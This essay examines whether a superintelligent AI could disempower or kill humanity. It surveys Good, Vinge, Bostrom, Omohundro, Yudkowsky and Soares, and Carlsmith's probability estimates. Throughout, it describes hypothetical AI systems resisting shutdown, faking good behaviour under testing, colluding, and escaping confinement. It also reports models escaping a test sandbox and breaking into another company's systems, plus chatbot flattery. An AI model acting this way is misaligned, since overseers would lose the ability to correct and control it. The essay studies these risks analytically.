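# Could an AI surpass every known intelligence and then decide that humanity is of no use?

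## What the claim says and where it comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the subject's vocabulary. Nobody has built a superintelligence, but mathematicians and computer scientists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether anyone could and what would then happen to people. In the bleakest popular version of the claim, a machine reaches an intelligence unlike anything people or computers have shown before, decides that people are of no use to it, and gets rid of them.

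The claim returned to the general news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused his employer and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%, according to CBS News, in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Max Tegmark, who researches AI at MIT, gave a figure "way above 50%" for a different outcome, that people will lose control in the next few decades if nothing restrains the race to build superintelligent robots by the billion. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told the same outlet that today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans.

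### Five steps

For the story to come true, five things have to happen: someone builds a machine that surpasses all known intelligence, the machine has goals of its own, those goals leave no place for humans, the machine can act on them, and nobody stops it.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Progress could stall at or below the human level. In his early paper *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom wrote only that he saw no good reason to call the chance of superintelligence within some living people's lifetimes negligible. A machine could outdo every mathematician and engineer and still pursue nothing between questions. If it did have goals, they might include human welfare, or be so easy to reconcile with it that no conflict arose. A machine with harmful goals could lack the money, factories or network access to carry them out. If it did begin to act on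 them, engineers could shut it down, or armies or other machines assigned to monitor it could stop it.

The scenario needs all five steps, so its probability is the product $P = p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5$, where each $p$ is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have happened. If each step has an 80% chance, the product is about 33%. At 50% each it is about 3%, and at 95% each it is 77%. Two people who differ only moderately at each step can therefore reach very different totals. Sceptics can underestimate the total if they treat the steps as independent. A machine that outthinks everybody is harder to stop for that reason, so someone who estimates the last step while picturing today's software will get a number that is too low.

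Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) divide the problem into broader questions. They ask how likely it is that people will create human-level AI this century and that an intelligence explosion will follow, and what the consequences would be. An intelligence explosion is a run of ever faster improvement in which AI systems design better AI systems.

"Goals of its own" here means final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake rather than as a means to something else. Most people, for example, want money as a means but want their children's happiness for its own sake. A machine can have a final goal without rebelling or becoming conscious. It might single-mindedly pursue something that its makers instilled by accident. The usual word for this is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The bad outcome could be disempowerment rather than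 extinction. Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its own future, which could happen even if everyone stayed alive and well fed.

### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Alan Turing considered this possibility in 1951, and he worried largely about human pride. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes his warning that even if people could keep thinking machines under control, for example by cutting the power at crucial moments, they would still "feel greatly humbled" as a species.

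The word "singularity" in this debate goes back to a single sentence in the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend John von Neumann. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Mathematicians use the term for a point at which a function stops being well behaved. Ulam's sentence contains nothing about intelligent machines or people dying.

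The idea of such a machine comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Turing in the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good was more certain than this argument justifies, because it doesn't establish how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each generation would take. Good also thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, but gave no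 calculation for this.

Good was unsure from the start what the machine would mean for humanity. He opened by writing that the survival of man depends on building it early. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He estimated its value at perhaps a million times that of the economist J. M. Keynes, whom an earlier writer had valued at 100,000 million pounds, but he was uncertain whether the value would be positive or negative. The human race might survive indefinitely, or it might "become redundant". That phrase is the closest the founding literature comes to the idea that a machine would have no use for people, but Good did not develop it, and in the same sentence he went on to ask whether a machine could feel pain.

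Good later became pessimistic. Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* describes a biographical note that Good wrote in the third person for an award in 1998. In it, Good suspects that "survival" in his famous opening line should read "extinction", because international competition will keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. The note gives no new argument about what an ultraintelligent machine would want, so Good changed his mind more about people than about machines.

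Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, joined the two ideas in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. In it, the singularity is the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which "our models must be discarded". Vinge expected humans to have the technical means to create such intelligence within thirty years, and the human era to end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Strictly, the intelligence explosion is a process, while the singularity is the supposed point after which machine intelligence exceeds human ability to predict or steer events. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues observe in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that people often use the two terms interchangeably.

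He used "the end of the human era" to cover several outcomes. Physical extinction was "one possibility", and perhaps not the scariest. He also imagined minds of roughly human capacity serving as components inside larger ones. In the best case he could think of, humans would become their own successors, and those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly. He doubted that anyone could confine a superintelligent machine, and compared it to a person under house arrest whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he suggested, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. The example illustrates well how greater ability could defeat confinement, but he assumes that the prisoner wants to get out.

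Vinge also explained how he might be wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the hardware of 1992 was as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. In that case, progress might level off because nobody could automate the design work needed for the next generation of hardware. Computers would then be very powerful, but there would be no runaway.

### Speed, numbers and quality

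Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that the whole far outperforms any existing mind or institution. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better, roughly as a human's is better than a chimpanzee's.

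Only a quality superintelligence would be a kind of intelligence unlike any that exists now. An AI that thought a million times faster than a human would get through a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds and a century of physics in under an hour. But the physics would still be of a familiar sort, and a patient human reader could in principle work through it. Combining many minds is similar, since research communities and large companies already do what no single member could. The example of superintelligence that Tegmark gave CBS News, a cluster of AIs that together are smarter than all eight billion people, is of this collective form, unless the individual AIs are also of a new kind.

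Vinge had drawn a similar line between "weak" superhumanity, which is only faster than human thought, and "strong" superhumanity, which differs in more than speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would produce any human insight. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence rested on the weak model. If so, the first half of the popular claim is stronger than the second half requires. People could lose control of their future to an AI that outpaced or outnumbered them, even if they could still understand it.

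Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter reject the comparison altogether. In the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), they argue that human and machine intelligence don't lie on a single scale. AI already far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do, so they think it makes no sense to ask which is more intelligent. This objection is only a small problem for Bostrom's general definition, which requires superiority domain by domain and so needs no common scale. It is a bigger problem for the notion of a quality superintelligence, because "smarter in kind" seems to presuppose some ordering of minds.

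### Four meanings of "no longer useful"

The phrase covers at least four different motives, and an argument for one of them is not an argument for the rest.

In films, a machine usually studies the history of war and pollution, concludes that people do not deserve to exist, and sets out to exterminate them. Such a machine would need a standard of worth that humanity fails to meet and a desire to enforce it.

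Indifference requires much less than deciding that humanity is of no use. Suppose a machine runs many factories and lets the oxygen in the air dwindle because oxygen rusts its equipment. The machine does not track whether humans can breathe, and it has made no judgement about them.

When the machine competes for resources, it does notice people, because they occupy resources it is trying to get. For example, farmers would be in its way if it set out to cover their farmland with solar panels.

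A machine could also disable people to remove a threat, before they can switch it off or build a rival to it, even if they own nothing it needs. Calling humans "useless" is then almost the opposite of the machine's reason for acting, which is that it thinks what they do matters.

In the serious literature, the danger comes from an AI's indifference to people, competition with them or removal of them as threats, usually in combination. The arguments rely on two ideas: that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), and that agents with very different final goals would want many of the same means, such as survival and resources (instrumental convergence). Hardly any of these writers defend the claim that an AI would judge humanity useless. Vinge does repeat a quip by the engineer Eric Drexler that, given what nanotechnology can do, perhaps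 governments "would simply decide that they no longer need citizens", but that is a decision by governments rather than AIs.

Uselessness alone is a poor motive for killing anyone. People have no use for most species but don't try to exterminate them. When people do wipe out a species, it is generally because they wanted its habitat or meat, feared it, or weren't paying attention. How well being useful would protect humans depends on the AI's motive. If the AI is indifferent to people, being useful helps, since an agent looks after its tools. If it competes with them for resources, their usefulness has to be worth more than the land and energy they take up. If it fears being switched off, being useful may not help at all.

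### How companies make present systems

Most of the AI systems now in the news are built around a large language model, a network of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, the model predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each guess an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers or actions. A human rater, another model, or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs) scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer chooses the examples and the scores rather than entering a list of goals, and training strengthens whatever tendencies score well, including some the developer did not intend.

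An agent, as companies now use the term, is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program gives the model a task and a record of what has happened so far. The model outputs a next step, such as a web search or a piece of code. The program carries out that step and gives the model the result, repeating the process until the task is done.

Riemer and Peter argue that such systems have no goals of their own, because the weights stay fixed while a model is in use and the goal is in external text that the loop supplies again at every cycle. This description of the machinery is accurate, but it proves less than they suggest because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which is meant to build lasting tendencies into the weights. A person who can't form new memories may still have steady preferences. Whether the tendencies of present models count as final goals is an open question.

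It may also matter less than it seems. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped their sealed environment during an internal security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Riemer and Peter, the models were only looking for loopholes that would help them solve the test. Even so, a goal that people had given the models led to a break-in at a company outside the test.

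People who have thought about the larger claim for any length of time tend to end up in one of four camps. Some, Eliezer Yudkowsky prominent among them, expect that a superintelligence would dispose of humanity. Others hold that the danger is real but uncertain, which is where a figure like Hubinger's belongs. Riemer and Peter are among those who see no such intelligence on its way. And some think that a wiser machine would not turn on humans at all. Vinge was drawn to a version of this when he recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he credited to Good: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. (He could not find where Good had written it, and reported that most of his friends didn't believe it.)

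The camps disagree on five questions. Has a machine yet done anything humans cannot understand? Can machine intelligence improve itself until no other intelligence compares? Do most goals lead an AI to seek power over humans? Would a superintelligence need humans, and would that need protect them? How do existing AI systems treat human interests?

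## The case that a superintelligence would dispose of humanity

As Collier recounts in *More Was Possible*, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to build a superintelligence, but he soon grew more worried about what one might do and turned the institute to that problem. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) is slightly milder, calling human extinction "the expected outcome".

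The argument starts from the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence. Its other premises are that companies cannot currently choose which goal they instil in an AI, and that a machine with the wrong goal would kill people because they were in its way. Bostrom and others worked out much of this before anyone had built a large language model.

### Why intelligence would not make a machine kind

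Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the orthogonality thesis and gave its standard defence. The thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This skill works equally well for any end, just as the same route-finding software can guide an ambulance to a patient or a burglar to a house. He imagines machines whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible.

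The standard example became the paperclip machine, which is highly intelligent, though people often take it for a story about a stupid machine. The machine may understand chemistry, finance and human psychology better than anyone alive, and it may know exactly why people would find its project monstrous. But that knowledge matters to its goal only when it helps the machine plan how to get more paperclips.

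Bostrom gives three reasons why a machine's intelligence might not stop it from disposing of humanity, even if doing so is wrong. The first comes from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also takes a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and behave as before. The other two reasons don't depend on Hume. A strong enough standing desire might override whatever motivation moral beliefs provide, or a machine might become extremely intelligent without ever forming such beliefs.

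Nick Bostrom also grants, for argument's sake, that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understood them would act on them. He argues that a machine could still be a superb planner while lacking some faculty needed to understand them fully. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the usual way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational. Even if he is right, the man could be brilliant at arranging for all his pain to fall on Tuesdays.

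Bostrom has to some extent won this argument by definition, since he has left moral insight out of what he calls intelligence. I think the definition is fair for this purpose, though,

 because skill at planning is what would make such a machine dangerous, whatever else it failed to grasp.

The larger limit is that the thesis concerns only what is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as impractical mathematical constructions and as physical machines. Even if he is right, we would still know little about which of these agents a company would end up with. Bostrom did add that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That was a natural view in 2012, when it was easy to picture programmers writing the goal by hand. But nobody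 writes a goal into a language model, so a goal that is easy to write down need not be one that training is likely to produce. Collier points out that the most capable systems learn from human writing, which carries human values and habits of thought.

### What almost any goal makes useful

In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) asked what an agent would do to pursue a goal, using the example of a robot that only wants to win at chess. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, so it will try to prevent that. A better algorithm would help it win more games for the rest of its existence, so it will try to improve itself. But if it damaged its goal in the process, it would spend the rest of its existence pursuing the wrong thing, so it will first work out exactly what its goal is and then protect it. More matter, energy and time would let it play more chess, so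 it will try to get them, with no built-in concern for whom it hurts. Omohundro compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

He also doubted that programmers could simply forbid any of this, because an intelligent system would look for a way around any barrier to its goal. If they gave the robot an aversion to changing its own code, for example, it might build a second program to do the changed computation for it.

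A little mathematics shows why survival matters to a machine that nobody told to survive. Economists describe an agent's preferences with a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a score. A rational agent picks the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o\mid a)$ is the chance that the action leads to outcome $o$. Let $U$ be the number of games the robot wins from now on. If it lets someone switch it off for good, every outcome scores zero. If it resists and has even a small chance of succeeding, the sum is positive. The word "survival" appears nowhere in $U$.

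Omohundro expects a real machine to become consistent in its preferences, relying on a theorem that an agent who does not act as if maximising expected utility is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. Omohundro thinks a machine able to inspect itself would find and remove such flaws. Bostrom is more cautious, because an agent that never meets anyone out to exploit it loses little by being somewhat inconsistent and saves the effort of fixing the inconsistencies.

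Omohundro's chess robot must also have a goal about the world. If its goal is to raise the number in an internal register that counts its wins, it can change the number without playing chess. Omohundro also allows for a few unusual cases in which an agent would change its own goals. For example, it might adopt a real desire for revenge and let its enemies see it in order to deter them.

Bostrom lists five convergent means: preserving oneself, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. He avoids Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge. He notes that people don't have a drive to file tax returns, but people with very different aims file them to avoid trouble.

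Each goal on the list has exceptions. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, provided that the others keep its goals. An agent with good advisers has less need to be clever, and a new technology may not be worth the resources needed to develop it. But Bostrom argues that even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips, which take only a little wire to make, might go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking its count, as long as it sacrificed nothing it cared about. With probes that build copies of themselves, it could reach much of the observable universe from a single launch. His most alarming conclusions concern a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals. He concedes that strategy complicates the picture when several agents have similar power, in ways that nobody fully understands.

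Philosophers have examined more closely whether the usefulness of power would give an AI enough reason to take over the world. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, discuss Nathaniel Sharadin's objection that extreme power often serves a goal no better than moderate power does, and that seizing it has downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for an agent far superior to humanity, and that more power keeps helping when a goal has no natural stopping point, such as "maximise pleasure" as opposed to "have fun tonight". They also consider the possibility that training produces competing habits instead of a single goal. Even then, they argue, training would favour the ability to plan, and an agent that plans would recognise how power is useful. They cite a formal result that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, but claim only that their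 argument is credible and say that establishing it would take extensive evidence. The argument depends heavily on AIs having open-ended goals, which they expect developers to have strong incentives to build.

### Why the makers would not get the goal they wanted

MIRI considers it very likely that the way companies build AI systems would lead a superintelligence to pursue the wrong goals, even though no company wants to build a paperclip machine.

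Yudkowsky and Soares describe modern AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up the training process, but they can't tell what the resulting system will do by reading its billions of weights. Yudkowsky and Soares also think that training for success produces something like wanting. They say the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win only in the sense that it defends its pieces, lays traps and takes advantage of openings. Companies are now trying to produce the same persistence in agents for much broader tasks.

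Training scores a model's behaviour, but different goals can produce the same behaviour. Suppose a company rewards an assistant whenever customers report that it solved their problem. A model whose goal is to help customers will score well, but so will one whose goal is only to get good reports, or one with some other goal that has learned that good reports keep it in service. As long as all three behave alike, training does not favour the one the company intended. The difference shows only when the model gets a new option, such as writing the reports itself.

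Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet it produced people who like sex and sweet and fatty food rather than people who care above all about leaving descendants. They went on to invent contraception and ice cream. In an earlier essay, quoted in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Yudkowsky stresses that human behaviour broke from what selection favoured long after farming began, in a rapid burst of new technology. On this reading, human desires had never matched what selection favoured, but for most of history people lacked the means to make the mismatch matter.

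The book's comparison with evolution has drawn more detailed criticism than any other part. Kraus notes that no engineer supervised evolution or paused it to run tests and make corrections. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that selection could not penalise a taste for ice cream because there was none in the ancestral environment, whereas AI developers can put the temptation into training and penalise the model for giving in. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing training to the work of a breeder, who has particular traits in mind, instead of to natural selection. *Genetic fitness* argues that fitness measures how strongly selection acts and is not the thing selected for, so the comparison suggests that AIs would mostly do what their training selected them to do. A commenter on *Genetic fitness*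 accepted most of its facts about evolution but still found natural selection a reasonable analogy for a model whose inner goals differ from its training objective.

Yudkowsky and Soares knew of the difference between evolution and AI training, which the *Resources for Chapter 4* of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies lists among the questions the chapter covers. They still deny that anyone can get the AI they want "just by training it to be nice and hoping". They can also point to a gap in Pope's objection. Developers can penalise a model for giving in to any temptation they can stage, but they can't stage a real opportunity to overpower humanity, and a model clever enough to use one might recognise a fake. Evolution shows that selecting for behaviour can produce unintended goals, but it is a single, unsupervised case, so we can't infer from it how often closely supervised training would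 fail or how bad the resulting goals would be.

Collier is suspicious of the argument because Yudkowsky has kept its conclusion while changing his reason for it. In 2006 he expected programmers to craft AIs by hand, and he believed the AIs' values would come out alien because they would shift suddenly as the machine improved itself. AIs are now grown through training instead, and he cites that as the reason their values would be alien. Collier adds that the known misbehaviour of these systems has not been very alien. Chatbots flatter their users because flattery keeps people engaged. "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage, as a human might. Developers have since made such outbursts rare, though she concedes that their methods may not work on far more capable systems.

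This counts more against "alien" than against "unchosen". The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were apparently looking for help with a test, which is a familiar human motive, but nobody at OpenAI had chosen the break-in.

### From the wrong goal to a lethal one

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect." In this scenario, the AIs compete with people for resources and are indifferent to them, but don't judge humanity's worth. Bostrom's argument also ends with a machine that has reasons to gather unlimited resources and remove threats to itself. He adds in a footnote that humans might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources".

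The most serious of those threats might be a rival superintelligence. Anyone who has built one can build another with different goals, and the second may be the only thing on Earth able to defeat the first.

In a passage that Collier quotes from their fifth chapter, Yudkowsky and Soares compare a future full of flourishing people to a house with a prime number of stones. Builders have nothing against prime numbers, but they have no reason to make sure the number of stones is prime. In the same way, a machine with strange purposes would have no reason to make sure that people flourish, since that is not the most efficient way to achieve anything it wants.

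The comparison is useful for showing that a happy future would not come about by default. It doesn't show that people would die, because a machine can fail to promote human happiness and still leave humans alone. That conclusion requires a machine that either expands until little is left over, as Bostrom's singleton does, or considers people dangerous, and whose goals give human welfare little or no weight. Training that aimed at kindness and missed might produce a machine that cared about people a little, or in a distorted way. Whether it spared them would then depend largely on how much it had to give up to do so.

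The *Resources for Chapter 5* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* anticipates several such replies, including that humans would be valuable as trading partners and that AI would leave people alone because the universe is big. According to Collier, the chapter also considers whether humans might make good pets. She finds some of the book's answers good and others less convincing, and complains that all of them could have been given in 2008.

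### Why they expect no second attempt

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares think "humanity only gets one shot at the real test" because the first serious failure with a superintelligence would leave nobody to learn from it.

They compare the problem to three kinds of engineering. A fault in a space probe may appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A reaction in a nuclear plant can grow faster than its operators can respond. Computer security has to withstand an opponent who looks for the one case the designers overlooked, and here the opponent might be the system itself. Bostrom's convergent means make the problem harder, because a machine with the wrong goal has a reason to resist correction, and to behave well while it is too weak to resist. He warns that a machine which cooperates because it serves its purpose would turn on people as soon as it expected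 to gain more by destroying them, however well it had behaved until then.

The authors don't think developers can rely on practising on weaker systems. Kraus quotes their argument that an AI which people can safely test "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on such tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. They also don't expect much from asking AIs to solve the problem, because an AI able to find the solution would already be too dangerous to trust, and humans couldn't tell a correct proposal from a wrong one. Kraus thinks this is too strong, since it is hard to rule out an AI that is capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone. He also suggests that cheap models could watch the more capable ones for signs of malice, and that billions of other AI agents might oppose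 a takeover. The authors answer that people couldn't steer those agents either, and that the agents might collude with one another and leave humans out.

Collier and Kraus both suspect that the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends on a hidden assumption that AI will jump abruptly from harmless to unstoppable. Collier finds only two sentences about a rapid takeoff in the book's introduction, and no defence of it. Yet the book's long central story depends on a rapid takeoff. An AI called Sable copies itself out of its makers' control, starts a pandemic and eventually covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels. The book's *Resources for Part II* cautions that the story "isn't a prediction". Kraus objects that the story still makes things too easy for Sable, because its makers do no real safety testing even though Sable can solve the most famous open problem in mathematics.

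Yudkowsky replied to Collier that his argument does not depend on a fast takeoff. She restated her objection in the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review. She argued that the story works only if an AI gains, overnight, both the ability and the desire to escape, and that the case against present safety methods works only if those methods reveal almost nothing about later systems.

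However gradual progress is, some system will be the first that could overpower humanity, and nobody will have tested that situation before. This part of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. But if progress is gradual, that system will closely resemble the one before it, which people will have studied and perhaps caught misbehaving. Smaller steps between systems make the earlier tests more informative and make it harder to maintain that they would all mislead.

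There is some evidence that AI can improve in large steps. MIRI points out that AI went from never beating the worst human professionals at Go to never losing to the best within about a year. But Go is a single game with exact rules and instant scoring. Yudkowsky once predicted that, across general intellectual work, AIs would spend almost no time between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier observes that they have spent a good deal of time there. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that humanity's own leap in capability is a poor guide to AI training because it had a cause peculiar to evolution. He says that in other animals, nearly everything one generation learns dies with it.

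### Near-certainty

According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. Many researchers accept most of the steps above but put the risk far lower. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has called 10% within twenty years a reasonable number, and on another occasion said he thought the risk was above 50%. MIRI quotes both statements.

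Much of the difference comes from which outcome each side treats as the default. Someone who multiplies the chances of five steps to disaster assumes that disaster requires all five. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect treat survival that way. They think that once a superintelligence exists, people survive only if its makers have given it the right goals, those goals last as it improves itself, the safeguards work on the first serious attempt, and every later developer also gets these things right. If survival required five such conditions and each had an 80% chance given the others, people would survive about a third of the time. For this calculation to give a 99.5% chance of doom, each condition's chance would have to be as low as about 35%.

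Both ways of counting are fair, but the second assumes that a superintelligence will kill people unless somebody prevents it. That assumption is the conclusion of the argument about wrong goals and resources, so each uncertainty in that argument should lower the final figure. If the evolution comparison is only suggestive, or a machine might care about people a little, people could survive even if nobody prevents the machine from killing them.

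In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers parables instead of a theory that data could refute. They are not neutral, since they run Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their complaint is fair about the final step of the argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say nobody could test and survive. It is less fair about the earlier steps, because researchers can check whether trained models resist correction or behave differently when cues suggest that nobody is watching, and can measure how abruptly abilities appear.

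A defender of the book can also give up its near-certainty and keep most of its conclusion. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the book in a review. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90% confident that everything will go right in a race to superintelligence, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that he was not optimistic about the people who would hold such power, since he expects humanity to make a mess of the future even if alignment goes well. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer than he was to relying on a single approach.

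## The case that the danger is real but uncertain

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many people at AI companies think that AI could end human life, or human control over the future, and that nobody can be sure either way. Hinton and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 both signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

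Most people who hold this view give a probability and a sentence or two of explanation. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave the fullest version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He split it into six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith assumes less than Yudkowsky. His argument doesn't depend on a machine that maximises a utility function, a sudden jump in ability, or a single system that comes to dominate the world. He is also wary of the popular argument that the fate of chimpanzees is in human hands because humans are cleverer. He points out that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will steer a good deal of how AI develops.

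The argument is about AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, using a model of the world accurate enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. They need not be superintelligent, because they could still be worse than people at many other tasks.

Premise 1 is that building these systems will be possible and affordable by 2070. Carlsmith put this at 65%, based on his own forecast of AI progress, and invited readers to substitute theirs. Premise 2, which he put at 80%, is that people will have strong incentives to build them. His main doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do the work that seems to require a system that plans.

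He had the most trouble with Premise 3, that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive enough to use. He put its probability at 40%. Developers might make a lot of progress by training hard against any power-seeking they can see, and he expected ordinary tests to expose many problems. A system could fool the tests by pretending, but only if it cared about being released, stood to gain from it and didn't get caught. But a company might release a system it had doubts about because the system was very profitable or a rival was about to release one.

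Premise 4 is that some of these systems will seek power in ways that do more than a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith gave this a 65% probability. He expected smaller incidents to come first, so the premise would hold only if people saw these warnings and responded badly.

Premise 5 is that the power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less everyone (40%). A trillion dollars of damage falls far short of that, and it would probably lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. But AI could improve too quickly for such corrections. Safe methods might also cost more, which would leave careful developers behind, and a system could behave well for years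 after its release until resisting human control became worth the risk.

Premise 6 is that all this would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith defines roughly as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to humanity. He put the probability at 95%, allowing a small chance that the AIs would make something good of the future themselves.

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Running product | Total if this premise were certain |
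|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some do over $1 trillion of damage in seeking power | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
| 5. This grows into permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| 6. That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

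None of the six premises requires an AI to judge humanity useless. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might harm people for familiar reasons, because they threaten it or compete with it for resources. But he adds that it might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling goods and services that people want.

The last column of the table shows that changing your mind about one premise can have little effect on the total. If the progress of the past five years has convinced someone that premise 1 is certain, their total rises from 5.1% to only 7.9%. Premises 3 and 5 have the most room to rise. Raising either from 40% to 80% doubles the total to 10.3%, and raising both brings it to 20.6%. Someone who thinks that training will mostly work, and so lowers premise 3 to 10%, gets a total of 1.3%.

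Carlsmith did a similar exercise with his own low and high guesses and got totals ranging from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate premises. Modest increases in two premises would have been enough, since putting premise 3 at 60% and premise 5 at 55% gives a total of 10.6%.

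### Whether a long chain of premises gives too low an answer

Yudkowsky calls the error he sees in calculations like this one the "multiple stage fallacy". Carlsmith takes the worry seriously and divides it into three parts.

People may judge the later premises as if the world were still as it is today, and they may do the same with the five steps to disaster. To judge premise 5 properly, they would have to imagine that AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage.

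People are also reluctant to give anything a very high probability. Someone who never goes above 90% can't get a combined probability higher than about 53% from six premises, or about 28% from twelve, whatever the truth is. A critic could make almost any prediction look unlikely by splitting it into enough premises.

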